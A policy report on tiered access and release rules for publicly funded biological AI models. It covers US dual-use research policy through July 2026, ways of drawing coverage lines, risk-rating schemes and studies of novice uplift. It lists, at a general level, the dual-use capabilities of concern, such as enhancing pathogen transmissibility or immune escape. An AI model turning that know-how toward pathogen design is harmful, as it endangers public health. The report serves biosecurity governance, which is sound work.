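# Tiered access rules for publicly funded AI models with chemical and biological uses

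## Scientific foundation models and the release decision

A scientific foundation model is a large AI model that learns from scientific data and that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Protein models learn from the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, or from the shapes those chains fold into. Genome models learn from DNA sequences, and molecule models learn from the structures of small chemical compounds and laboratory measurements of them. "Biological AI tool" is a wider term for any AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs biological things, from a genome model with billions of parameters to a small program that does one job.

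Biologists use these models to save laboratory work. AlphaFold, a protein model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Researchers published the shape of the COVID-19 virus's surface protein, the target of the vaccines, in early 2020, six weeks after the virus's genome became public. A US National Academies committee judged in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that newer tools could predict the shape of a similar protein in hours. Other models propose proteins that do not exist in nature, suggest changes to make a vaccine more stable, or search for molecules that might work as drugs.

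### What a developer can release

A developer can share or withhold each part of a finished model. The training data are the examples the model learned from. The weights are the numbers it learned, and anyone who has them and the code can run and change the model without oversight. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change what it does well, which usually takes far less data and computing than training a new model from scratch.

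In an open release, the developer posts weights, code and data for anyone to download. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to a model on the developer's computers, usually through a programming interface (API). Managed access is the general name for rules on who may use a model or dataset, in what form and under what oversight.

A laboratory that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but it cannot recall published weights because other people already have copies. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives this as one of the main reasons why biological tools are hard to govern. Publishing the weights also weakens other controls, since logging requests, cutting off users and screening outputs all assume that the developer still runs the model, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point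 out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

Restricting access also hinders science. Other researchers can properly check a result only if they can run the model behind it, and much of the field's work reuses existing models. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI counted 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that 253, about one in five, were fine-tuned versions of an existing model. Of these, 58 were based on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. AlphaFold exists because laboratories spent decades depositing protein structures in a public database, and the National Academies committee recommended that US agencies fund more public, AI-ready data of that kind.

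Access restrictions can also block legitimate researchers. The developers of AlphaFold 3 had planned to prevent users of its hosted version from designing with certain viral sequences, and the block affected a group of expert vaccine researchers working on mpox. They gained access after several weeks, according to testimony heard by the National Academies committee. A delay of a few weeks is tolerable outside an epidemic but serious during one.

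Restricting a model may also only delay the spread of its capabilities. Frontier chatbots need enormous computing power, so governments can at least try to control the chips used to train them. Most biological models are small, and according to Epoch AI the largest biological training runs use roughly a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier run. Data limits progress on these models more than computing power does. If one university withholds a model, another with the same data can probably build something close to it, so the value of withholding depends on how hard the data is to get.

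### From a computer design to physical harm

The case for restricting some of these models rests on the idea of dual-use research, which is done for good ends but whose results could also be used to cause harm. Understanding which changes make a virus less dangerous involves understanding which make it more dangerous, so a model that captures one also captures the other. In one early demonstration, researchers turned a drug-discovery model into a generator of candidate toxic molecules within hours.

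However, a computer design cannot cause harm until someone obtains the materials, makes the agent, tests whether it behaves as predicted, produces enough of it and delivers it. Each step takes equipment and practical skill, and failure is common. Many companies that make DNA to order add a barrier at the materials stage by checking what customers order and who they are, a practice known as synthesis screening. The National Academies committee found that AI contributes mainly to design and that biological tools do not necessarily make the physical work easier, but it warned that automated laboratories might.

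### What the models could do in 2025, and since

The committee reported in March 2025, and it kept three tasks apart that public discussion tends to run together.

| Task | Finding in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing a single biomolecule, such as a toxin | Available tools can do it; any resulting harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools may model a few specific relevant features; thin data and biological complexity limit them |
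| Designing a virus from scratch | No available tool can do it, and no known dataset could train one |

The gap between the top and bottom rows comes from biology. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, but how severe a disease is, or how readily it spreads, depends on many genes acting together, on the host and on evolution, and few datasets connect a virus's sequence to these traits. The National Academies committee noted that a public repository held more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus, yet researchers had measured properties such as escape from vaccine-induced antibodies for only a small fraction of them. The committee therefore proposed an "if-then" strategy that uses data as an early warning, in which the arrival of a certain kind of dataset triggers a check for the matching capability.

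Six months later, part of the table's last row was out of date. Researchers at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used a genome model called Evo to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. The work appeared in *Science* that August. They trained the model further on one well-studied virus and about 15,000 of its relatives, had it generate some 700,000 candidates, made 285 of them and found that 16 worked (The New York Times, 2026). Some multiplied faster than the natural virus.

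The new viruses closely resemble natural ones and infect only bacteria, and the team began with thousands of related genomes and a test that takes a dish of bacteria. The result therefore doesn't transfer easily to viruses that spread between people, and Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. But the blanket claim that no tool can design a virus is no longer true, and a funder who wrote it into a policy in 2025 would have needed to revise it within the year.

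Who can use the tools has also changed. In 2025 the committee could still say that exploiting them took some expertise. General-purpose AI agents can now choose a suitable biological tool and operate it, at least for initial tasks, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. How much this helps a beginner depends on whether the work is done in a laboratory or on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. They also cite a 2026 study of work done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts at a June 2025 roundtable, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological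 Risks* (2026), distinguished chatbots, which may increase the number of people able to attempt something, from specialised design tools, which may raise the limit of what skilled people can achieve. Release rules for scientific models mostly affect what skilled people can achieve, though agents are starting to combine the two effects.

### How many tools there are, and how few have safeguards

Two figures come up often in this debate, and both are looser than they look.

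The Global Risk Index, a 2025 study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and rated 57 leading ones for misuse potential. Zakaria, who worked on the study, gave a slightly higher total of 1,131 in a January 2026 presentation: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. Both totals include only the tools a particular search found, and the difference between them is too small to matter. The growth matters more, since almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of the 57 leading tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

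The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Its source is a short Epoch AI announcement, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which reported that "fewer than 3%" of a collection of more than 360 models had safeguards, such as filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. The collection favoured recent and prominent models, so it was not a random sample of the field.

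In Epoch AI's newer, larger count, 3.2% of 1,196 models have safeguards, which is close to the earlier figure. The share falls to 1.4% without frontier chatbots, 95% of which have safeguards. This count also treats risk evaluations separately from safeguards, so its percentages and the earlier one do not measure quite the same thing.

Neither percentage means that 97% of dangerous tools are unprotected, because most of the models in the collection may not need safeguards. A model that predicts how well an industrial enzyme tolerates heat, for example, probably doesn't. A reported safeguard can also offer little protection. A developer who leaves data out of training and then posts the weights cannot stop someone else from training the model on that data. The figure most relevant to release is that only 3% of the models Epoch AI examined reported either a risk assessment or a test for dangerous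 capabilities before release. For the rest, there is no public record that anyone considered the risk, even for models that could quickly have been judged to pose none.

Most developers release at least one component of their models. About 58% of the models come with the code to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights, while 3.8% are available only through an API.

### Who decides when the money is public

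Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, so the decision to release one often falls to people who work on public grants. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, companies account for many of the most prominent models and some keep their tools private, though open tools such as Boltz-2 are still widely used. If more companies close their models, open science will depend more on what publicly funded laboratories release.

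At least four parties can influence the decision to release a model. The funder can attach conditions before the model exists, when they are easiest to meet. The institution employs the researchers, signs for the grant and runs any committees that review risky work. The developer chooses the training data and, in practice, releases the model. The journal sees the work last and often asks for code and data so that readers can check it, but the weights may already have been online for months.

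For now, most of the responsibility falls on the developer. The Evo team chose on its own initiative to leave viruses that infect humans out of its training data, along with similar viruses of other animals, plants and fungi. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the precaution to The New York Times, adding that such developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere". The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had issued a new policy on high-risk experiments the week before. Its prohibitions do not cover work done only on a computer unless that work involves an "entity of concern", and nobody has settled how that phrase applies to a virus that has never existed.

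### An example project

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory uses a public grant to build a genome model that helps biologists work out what stretches of DNA do. The laboratory then fine-tunes a second version on new measurements of how genetic changes alter the behaviour of a dangerous human virus, to help vaccine designers anticipate new variants. These measurements are also the scarce kind of data that the National Academies committee wanted monitored.

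The laboratory, the university and the funder now face these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Do any rules apply to a computer model, and if so, to both versions or only to the fine-tuned one?
2. How far could each version contribute to serious harm, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 4 (high)?
3. Who checks that rating before release, and can they say no?
4. Should the laboratory pause the work, or hold back the paper, while the reviewers decide?
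5. Should it post the weights, release only some parts, or offer hosted access?
6. Which data should stay out of training, and who may have the virus measurements themselves?
7. If access is limited, which users qualify, and who watches what they do?
8. Chemists at the same university are building a molecule model. Do the same answers suit them?
9. Which of these commitments belong in the grant terms, and who enforces them after the money runs out?

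## Deciding which models the rules cover

The university in the example project must first find out whether any rule applies to a computer model. US rules on dual-use research developed around laboratory experiments. Since 2004, officials have changed the scope of these rules several times, switching between listing specific dangerous organisms and describing what makes an experiment dangerous. Anyone who writes release rules for models faces the same choice.

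### Twenty years of lists and definitions

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed extra review for seven kinds of experiment, each defined by its effect: making a vaccine ineffective, making a microbe resistant to useful drugs, making it more virulent, helping it spread, changing the hosts it infects, helping it escape detection, or making it easier to use as a weapon. The committee did not limit these effects to a list of organisms.

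A 2012 policy for federal agencies and a 2014 policy for the institutions they fund set up oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC). Both applied only to work that involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and also fell into one of seven categories of experiment, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the federal preparedness agency. Institutions could choose to review worrying projects that didn't meet both conditions, but the federal government did not oversee those reviews.

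In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services dropped the list, but only for funding decisions. Its framework applied to any pathogen that an experiment had made more transmissible or more virulent, provided the pathogen was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause severe disease. The requirement of severe disease soon looked too strict, because COVID-19 devastated the world despite its low fatality rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that the government's biosecurity advisers wanted to review work on less lethal pathogens too. The advisers also discussed software that could be used to work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

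In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) combined the two approaches in one policy. Category 1 kept the grid and expanded it to nine effects and, by the training provider CITI Program's count, 91 agents and toxins. Category 2 had no list and covered any pathogen that was likely to spread widely and cause "moderate to severe disease", or that an experiment might make likely to do so. An effect counted only if experts would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood.

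Institutions had a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months. On 7 May, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew its notice on the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

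### The July 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) approved its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July and published it on 28 July. The policy replaces all earlier policies and restricts two categories of research.

The first category, dangerous gain-of-function research, can no longer receive federal money. It means work on a biological agent that aims at, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes, and that could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

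1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
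5. changing the hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money, but a new independent review body must first find that it does not meet the definition.

The second category is international research of concern. Federal agencies may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or research by an institution or individual of concern anywhere outside the United States. Other foreign research in a country with weak oversight needs a risk assessment before it can be funded if it could threaten public health or security.

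The seven outcomes follow the 2012 categories almost word for word, but the list of organisms is gone. A "biological agent" now means any microorganism, infectious material or component of either that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing. The term also covers biologically derived toxins. The United States Government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one.

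Read literally, the new definition covers the viruses that the Evo team designed, because they kill bacteria. Changing which bacteria such a virus infects is ordinary laboratory work, and only the condition about significant negative societal consequences excludes it. That condition now narrows the scope, as the list of 15 used to. The policy gives examples of such consequences, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but sets no threshold. The consequences can also include an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known.

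| Policy | Organisms | Effects | Work done only on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven | Outside the rules |
| 2017 | Any enhanced pathogen likely to cause a severe pandemic | More spread or more severe disease | Outside the rules |
| 2024, Category 1 | 91 listed agents and toxins | Nine | Voluntary guidance |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential | Four | Voluntary guidance |
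| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven | Not prohibited, unless an "entity of concern" takes part |

### Work done only on a computer

In 2024 the government encouraged institutions to oversee computational research that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin, whoever paid for the research. Reviewers were to consider whether the work should go ahead and how to share its results and datasets. This guidance came close to a release rule for biological models, but institutions could ignore it without penalty.

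The 2026 policy has real force but leaves most models out. Its computational clause exempts "purely computational" research from the prohibitions, including the development of models and software and their use to design new agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The policy uses that phrase for countries, institutions and individuals. The exemption therefore depends on who does the work and where, not on which virus, real or invented, the model describes. The prohibitions apply again when a proposal includes plans to make or modify, in the laboratory, an agent that came from computational work. The White House science office is also to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

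A model developer who applies for federal life-science money must still state in writing whether the project meets the gain-of-function definition, because the policy's definition of life-science research includes genomics and bioinformatics. The policy does not define "purely computational", and many projects mix computational and laboratory work.

The example project is one of them. The general genome model involves only computing, so the prohibitions do not apply to it. Training the second version is also computing, but its data came from experiments in which researchers had to make variants of a dangerous human virus, or of a harmless stand-in, and test how they behaved. If those experiments risked producing a variant that escapes vaccines, they could fall under the second outcome and need review, or lose their funding. But once the data exist, nothing in the policy prevents the laboratory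 from training a model on them and posting the weights. The policy applies again if the laboratory later wants to build one of the model's designs. If a listed foreign institution trains the model abroad, federal money cannot pay for that work, although the model would be no more dangerous.

Experts had pointed out this gap before the policy appeared. The National Academies held a workshop in April 2025 because the existing frameworks, built for physical laboratory work, were little help in weighing the risks and benefits of computational studies. Several participants thought biological models could match or exceed the capabilities those frameworks were meant to control.

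Other rules do not fill the gap. In November 2026 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, but the duties apply to suppliers and their customers, not necessarily to the developers of design tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). According to the same briefing, Congress has passed no law giving an agency broad authority over AI in biology. The European Union's AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. A public funder that wants its release rules to cover such models will have to define for itself which ones are included.

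### What a list misses and what a definition blurs

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta published an account of how they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus apparently extinct in nature, from commercially made DNA. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite the reported cost of about $100,000 as a sign of how cheap this kind of work has become. Horsepox itself poses little threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics objected because they feared the paper would help someone bring smallpox back.

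The 2012 policy included rebuilding an extinct agent among its seven categories, but it applied only to 15 listed agents, and horsepox was not one of them. The 2017 framework did not cover horsepox either, because nobody expected the virus to cause a pandemic. The 2026 definition probably does cover it, because its seventh outcome applies to any extinct agent and an information hazard can count as a harmful consequence. But a condition on US federal funding would not have stopped the horsepox experiment, because a private company paid for it.

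In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue more generally that species names are no longer a reliable guide to danger, because biologists can now take parts from one organism to give another a new trait. A list of dangerous species can also reassure people who would otherwise be watching for something new. They do see uses for lists, mainly in controlling access to whole organisms, and they accept that a list sets a clear boundary that is easy to follow.

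The 2026 policy lacks that line, and critics have called it unclear or too broad. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research for more than a decade, gave the 2024 policy, with its list, an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He said the possible implementations of the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in an article excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy's broadly defined categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government, however, calls the policy a "single, clear standard" in ASPR's *United States Government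 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

The suspension of tuberculosis research in 2025 gives some support to the scientists who criticised the 2026 text. The 2024 policy expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list, but the 2025 executive order had no such list. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended that year concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted antibody studies had no direct link to a pathogen. The suspensions came before the 2026 text, and the scientists criticised that text before agencies had written their guidance on it, so officials may yet apply it more narrowly. But the suspensions show that cautious administrators can halt work like this when they have to apply a broad definition quickly.

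The harm done by a vague definition depends on the consequences of being covered. It is small if researchers only have to fill in a one-page form and have a short conversation. The 2026 policy attaches a funding ban to a vague definition, so researchers have good reason to avoid any work that might be covered.

The 2024 policy took a more useful approach, describing work that would normally fall outside Category 2 as well as defining the category. Its examples included disease surveillance that does not modify the pathogen, vaccine production, and tests of antiviral drugs. Researchers still had to report unexpected results. A funder could likewise define the dangerous class of models in general terms, then name kinds that are normally outside it, such as those that predict how well industrial enzymes tolerate heat. Most developers could then quickly tell whether the rules cover their model.

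### Computing power as the line

The US government has tried one boundary designed for models, based on the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations (individual additions and multiplications). The threshold for general-purpose models was 10^26, a thousand times higher. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about three years to reach the biological threshold. A well-funded public laboratory can reach it with a hundred such chips in about 12 days, or longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

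By early 2025, at least two models had passed the threshold: the protein model ESM3 and Evo 2, a successor to the Evo genome model. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the order, which ended the reporting requirement. The order had required reporting but had not restricted release, so the episode offers little evidence about whether a compute rule would improve safety.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards. But compute measures the size of a training run and is a poor guide to what the model learned. A very large model of crop genomes would exceed a compute threshold, while the drug-discovery model that researchers redirected towards toxic molecules would probably have stayed far below it.

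Fine-tuning makes this worse. The example project's second version may take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the general model, so a rule that counts each training run separately could cover the general model and miss the one trained on virus measurements. Adding the original run to the total fixes this, but the rule then also covers every harmless adaptation of a large model, and such adaptations are common.

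### Dangerous capabilities as the line

In *Science* in 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues called for mandatory rules to stop advanced biological models from contributing substantially to large-scale dangers such as epidemics. A rule of this kind applies to a model based on what it can do, whatever its size.

For the content of the rule, Pannu and colleagues start from the dual-use categories in the 2024 policy and match each with an emerging AI capability. Each effect of an experiment becomes something a model might predict or design. The capabilities of concern are thus the ability to work out changes that would:

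- make a pathogen spread more easily within or between species;
- make it more virulent, or give a harmless microbe the ability to cause disease;
- make a toxin more potent, or produce a new one;
- make an agent more stable in the environment or easier to disseminate;
- change which hosts or tissues it infects;
- hide it from standard tests;
- defeat drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures;
- overcome immunity that people or animals already have;
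- make a population more susceptible.

The team would test first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, because a toxin can harm many people but does not spread from person to person. In early 2025, the team judged that researchers had fully realised and validated only one of its examples, generating viral variants that evade immunity.

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) makes an earlier version of the argument and sets out the standard more fully. A model matters if it would "substantially simplify, accelerate or enable" work capable of causing a pandemic in people, a comparable outbreak in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. The user's intent is irrelevant, so accidents count as well as attacks. Models are compared with what people can already do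 using existing tools, so one that repeats what a search engine offers would not count.

This boundary tracks the danger better than computing power does, and it does not depend on naming viruses, but it has practical drawbacks. A laboratory learns what its model can do only after paying to train it, and there are no agreed tests. Checking a dangerous prediction in the laboratory may mean making the dangerous substance or organism, so testers need harmless substitutes. Words such as "substantially" also repeat the vagueness that scientists disliked in the 2026 policy, unless someone defines them with measurable thresholds.

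In the example project, the second version fits the list's description if it predicts immune escape or transmissibility well. The general model probably falls outside it. That could change under the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which included models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks. That wording accounts for fine-tuning, but it makes the boundary depend on what other people might do later, and a strict reader could apply it to almost any capable genome model with open weights.

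### Training data as the line

A funder could also decide which models to cover by their training data. Because data on pathogen traits are the scarce input, the rules could cover any model trained on measurements of how genetic changes affect a dangerous pathogen's spread, severity or resistance to immunity. A proposed scheme of Biosecurity Data Levels would grade datasets in roughly this way.

Such a rule covers the example project's second version from the day the laboratory writes its grant application, and no one has to train or test a model to know this. The general model is not covered if its training data contain no such measurements.

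The rule misses models that acquire a worrying ability from data that look harmless, and general models that somebody else later fine-tunes. It can also cover models it shouldn't, since a small program that only recognises known variants for a diagnostic test might use the same measurements as the vaccine designers. The rule still needs either a list of organisms or a broad definition to decide which data come from a "dangerous pathogen". A list does less harm here than it did in the DURC policies, because a funder can add a new virus when measurements of it begin to appear, often before anyone has trained a model on them.

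| Boundary | General genome model | Version trained on virus measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 US policy | Outside | Outside, though the experiments behind the data may need review |
| More than 10^23 operations | Inside only if the training run was very large | Outside, unless the original run counts too |
| Dangerous capabilities | Probably outside | Inside if its predictions are good |
| Type of training data | Outside | Inside |

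A funder can combine these criteria because the information for them becomes available at different times. When a laboratory applies for money, the funder can use its data plan and a rough estimate of computing power to decide which projects need a closer look. The data plan would identify most of these projects, and the compute threshold would catch unusually large models that it missed. After training, the funder can use evidence of a model's capabilities to exempt one that was flagged unnecessarily, such as the diagnostic program. It can also apply the rules to a model that turned out more capable than its developers expected, provided the grant requires them to report this before they post the weights.

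Coverage should require only that someone rate the model before release. If it automatically meant closed weights, developers would fight over every word of the definition, as pathogen researchers are now doing. Funders would also feel pressure to define coverage so narrowly that it missed risky models, as earlier pathogen rules missed the synthesis of horsepox.

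## Rating a model's risk

If the funder's rules cover both versions of the example genome model, someone must rate each version from 1 to 4 on a scale the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in January 2026. The level decides who may use a model and in what form. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, based the scheme on a workshop and interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. It relies on expert judgement, and they say nobody has yet established best practice for rating these tools.

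### Assigning a level

A developer first identifies what kind of tool the model is. Carter and Butchello list eight kinds, among them protein engineering, genome design, prediction of pathogen traits and automated experiment planning, and describe what a malicious user might attempt with each. For example, someone could use a model that predicts pathogen traits to look for features that make a disease more severe, or use a genome design model to try to get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's checks. The developer then judges how much the model would help with the scenarios listed for its kind.

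Three aggravating factors can then push the level up:

- **New experimental data.** Pathogen data are scarce, so a model that learned from fresh measurements, or whose developers tested it against them, may do things no other model can. Data collected at large scale, or in repeated rounds of measuring and retraining, count for more.
- **Novel designs.** The model can produce working molecules that look very different from anything in nature. Laboratory confirmation raises the level further.
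- **Generality.** The model works across a wide range of organisms.

Finally the developer looks for the closest match among four examples.

| Level | Capability for misuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
| 2 | Low | A broad model of protein or genome sequences that works across many forms of life, with no laboratory validation |
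| 3 | Medium | A model that designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus to get past existing immunity, and probably works for no other virus |
| 4 | High | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new data on how different variants behave |

The examples are more useful than the factors because it isn't obvious how to combine the factors into a level. Generality is supposed to raise the level, yet the narrow level 3 model rates higher than the level 2 model, which is about as general as a biological model can be. This is presumably because the level 3 model's task, getting past immunity, is close to one of the misuse scenarios, while nobody has tested the general model's output in a laboratory. Carter and Butchello give no weights or cut-offs, so two careful developers could easily rate the same model a level apart.

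Novelty is a particularly unreliable factor in rating risk. Chan and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar sequence is not necessarily dangerous. A serious pathogen also has to multiply in its host, spread, and survive the immune response. They also conclude that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern, citing work in which Evo 2's working viruses stayed close to known ones.

Carter and Butchello say risk depends on both a model's capabilities and the chance that somebody would succeed in using it to cause harm, but the scheme's four levels mostly measure capability. Judging that chance of success takes knowledge of how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck, what other tools are available and who might try. Few university laboratories have access to people who know this. The levels are a shortcut for developers who can't get a full assessment.

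Even a rough rating is worth making before training begins. A laboratory that expects level 3 or 4 can budget for hosting the model, which is hard to arrange after the grant has run out.

### The Global Risk Index

Carter and Butchello adapted their misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index, the RAND Europe study of more than 1,100 biological tools. A model that looks dangerous under both schemes has therefore not been flagged by two independent assessments.

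Zakaria describes the six steps the index team followed. They defined the eight categories of tool, searched for examples and cut the list to 57 "finalists". They mapped the finalists by release date, country and place in the chain of steps that leads to harm, then assessed each tool and gave it a composite score. The assessment covers each tool's capability for misuse, maturity and availability, according to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon paper that builds on the index.

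RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the finalists (23%) were "Red", the group for which the team recommended action, and 15 (26%) were "Amber", the middle group. About 51% needed no immediate action. The other widely quoted finding is that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential, or eight of the 13, were fully open.

These numbers are small enough that one disputed classification can noticeably change the percentages. If one of the eight open tools turned out to be only partly open, 61.5% would fall to 54%. The 23% is also easy to misuse because it covers only the 57 leading tools. Applying it to all 1,100 or so would suggest about 250 dangerous tools, but the index identified 13 and gave no composite score to the tools that missed the final list.

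Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's capability for misuse and how accessible it was. This result gets less attention than others, but it should bother funders most. If developers had been holding back their riskiest tools, the more capable ones should have been harder to get. A sample of 57 could hide a modest tendency to restrict riskier tools, but there's no sign of a strong one.

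The index has limits for a developer who wants to rate a model. It does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues read this as a deliberate choice to avoid pointing people towards the most dangerous ones, which seems sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot check individual scores and developers cannot look up a similar model. The index also includes availability, which is useful to a government that needs to know which worrying tools are already public, but a developer choosing between open and restricted release has to judge capability alone.

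The scores also go out of date quickly. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND describes existing assessments, including its own earlier work, as "mostly static and descriptive", and is building an observatory that will continuously search for new tools and rate them. The plan includes a calculator that will let developers assess their own models by entering each model's characteristics and their release plans. RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate. A funder could reasonably ask applicants to use it once it exists, as long as nobody treats the result as clearance.

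### From scores to actual harm

Both schemes rate what a model can do on a computer. How well those ratings predict real-world harm is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from chatbots, because those are the systems researchers have tested with human users.

Benchmark scores are limited evidence of a model's risk. Chan and colleagues found that the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. But a written question already describes the problem, and much of the difficulty in a laboratory lies in noticing it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the practices of eight AI developers and concluded that public benchmarks saturate rapidly and almost always miss many real-world complexities. Once every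 new model scores near the top of a benchmark, its scores can't be used to distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

The best check on the benchmarks so far is the randomised trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Half the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading chatbots of summer 2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks they worked alone, without instruction, on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for a more worrying workflow. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

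The trial may have missed a real benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The chatbot group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and participants who used the chatbots more heavily did no better on the one task where the team could check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

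Results differ for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The often-quoted figure of 4.16 from this study is an odds ratio; accuracy a little more than tripled. On one long-form virology test, however, novices with and without chatbots scored about the same.

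Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, discusses both trials in *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). He argues that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Neither trial tested a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This arrangement would largely remove the barrier that stopped most of Hong's participants. Turner's later review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), covers the gap between evaluation scores and an estimate of real-world risk, and the work needed to connect them.

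Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that researchers overstate how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, and that trials like Hong's therefore understate the risk. The disagreement is hard to settle because the decisive experiment would have people attempt something dangerous.

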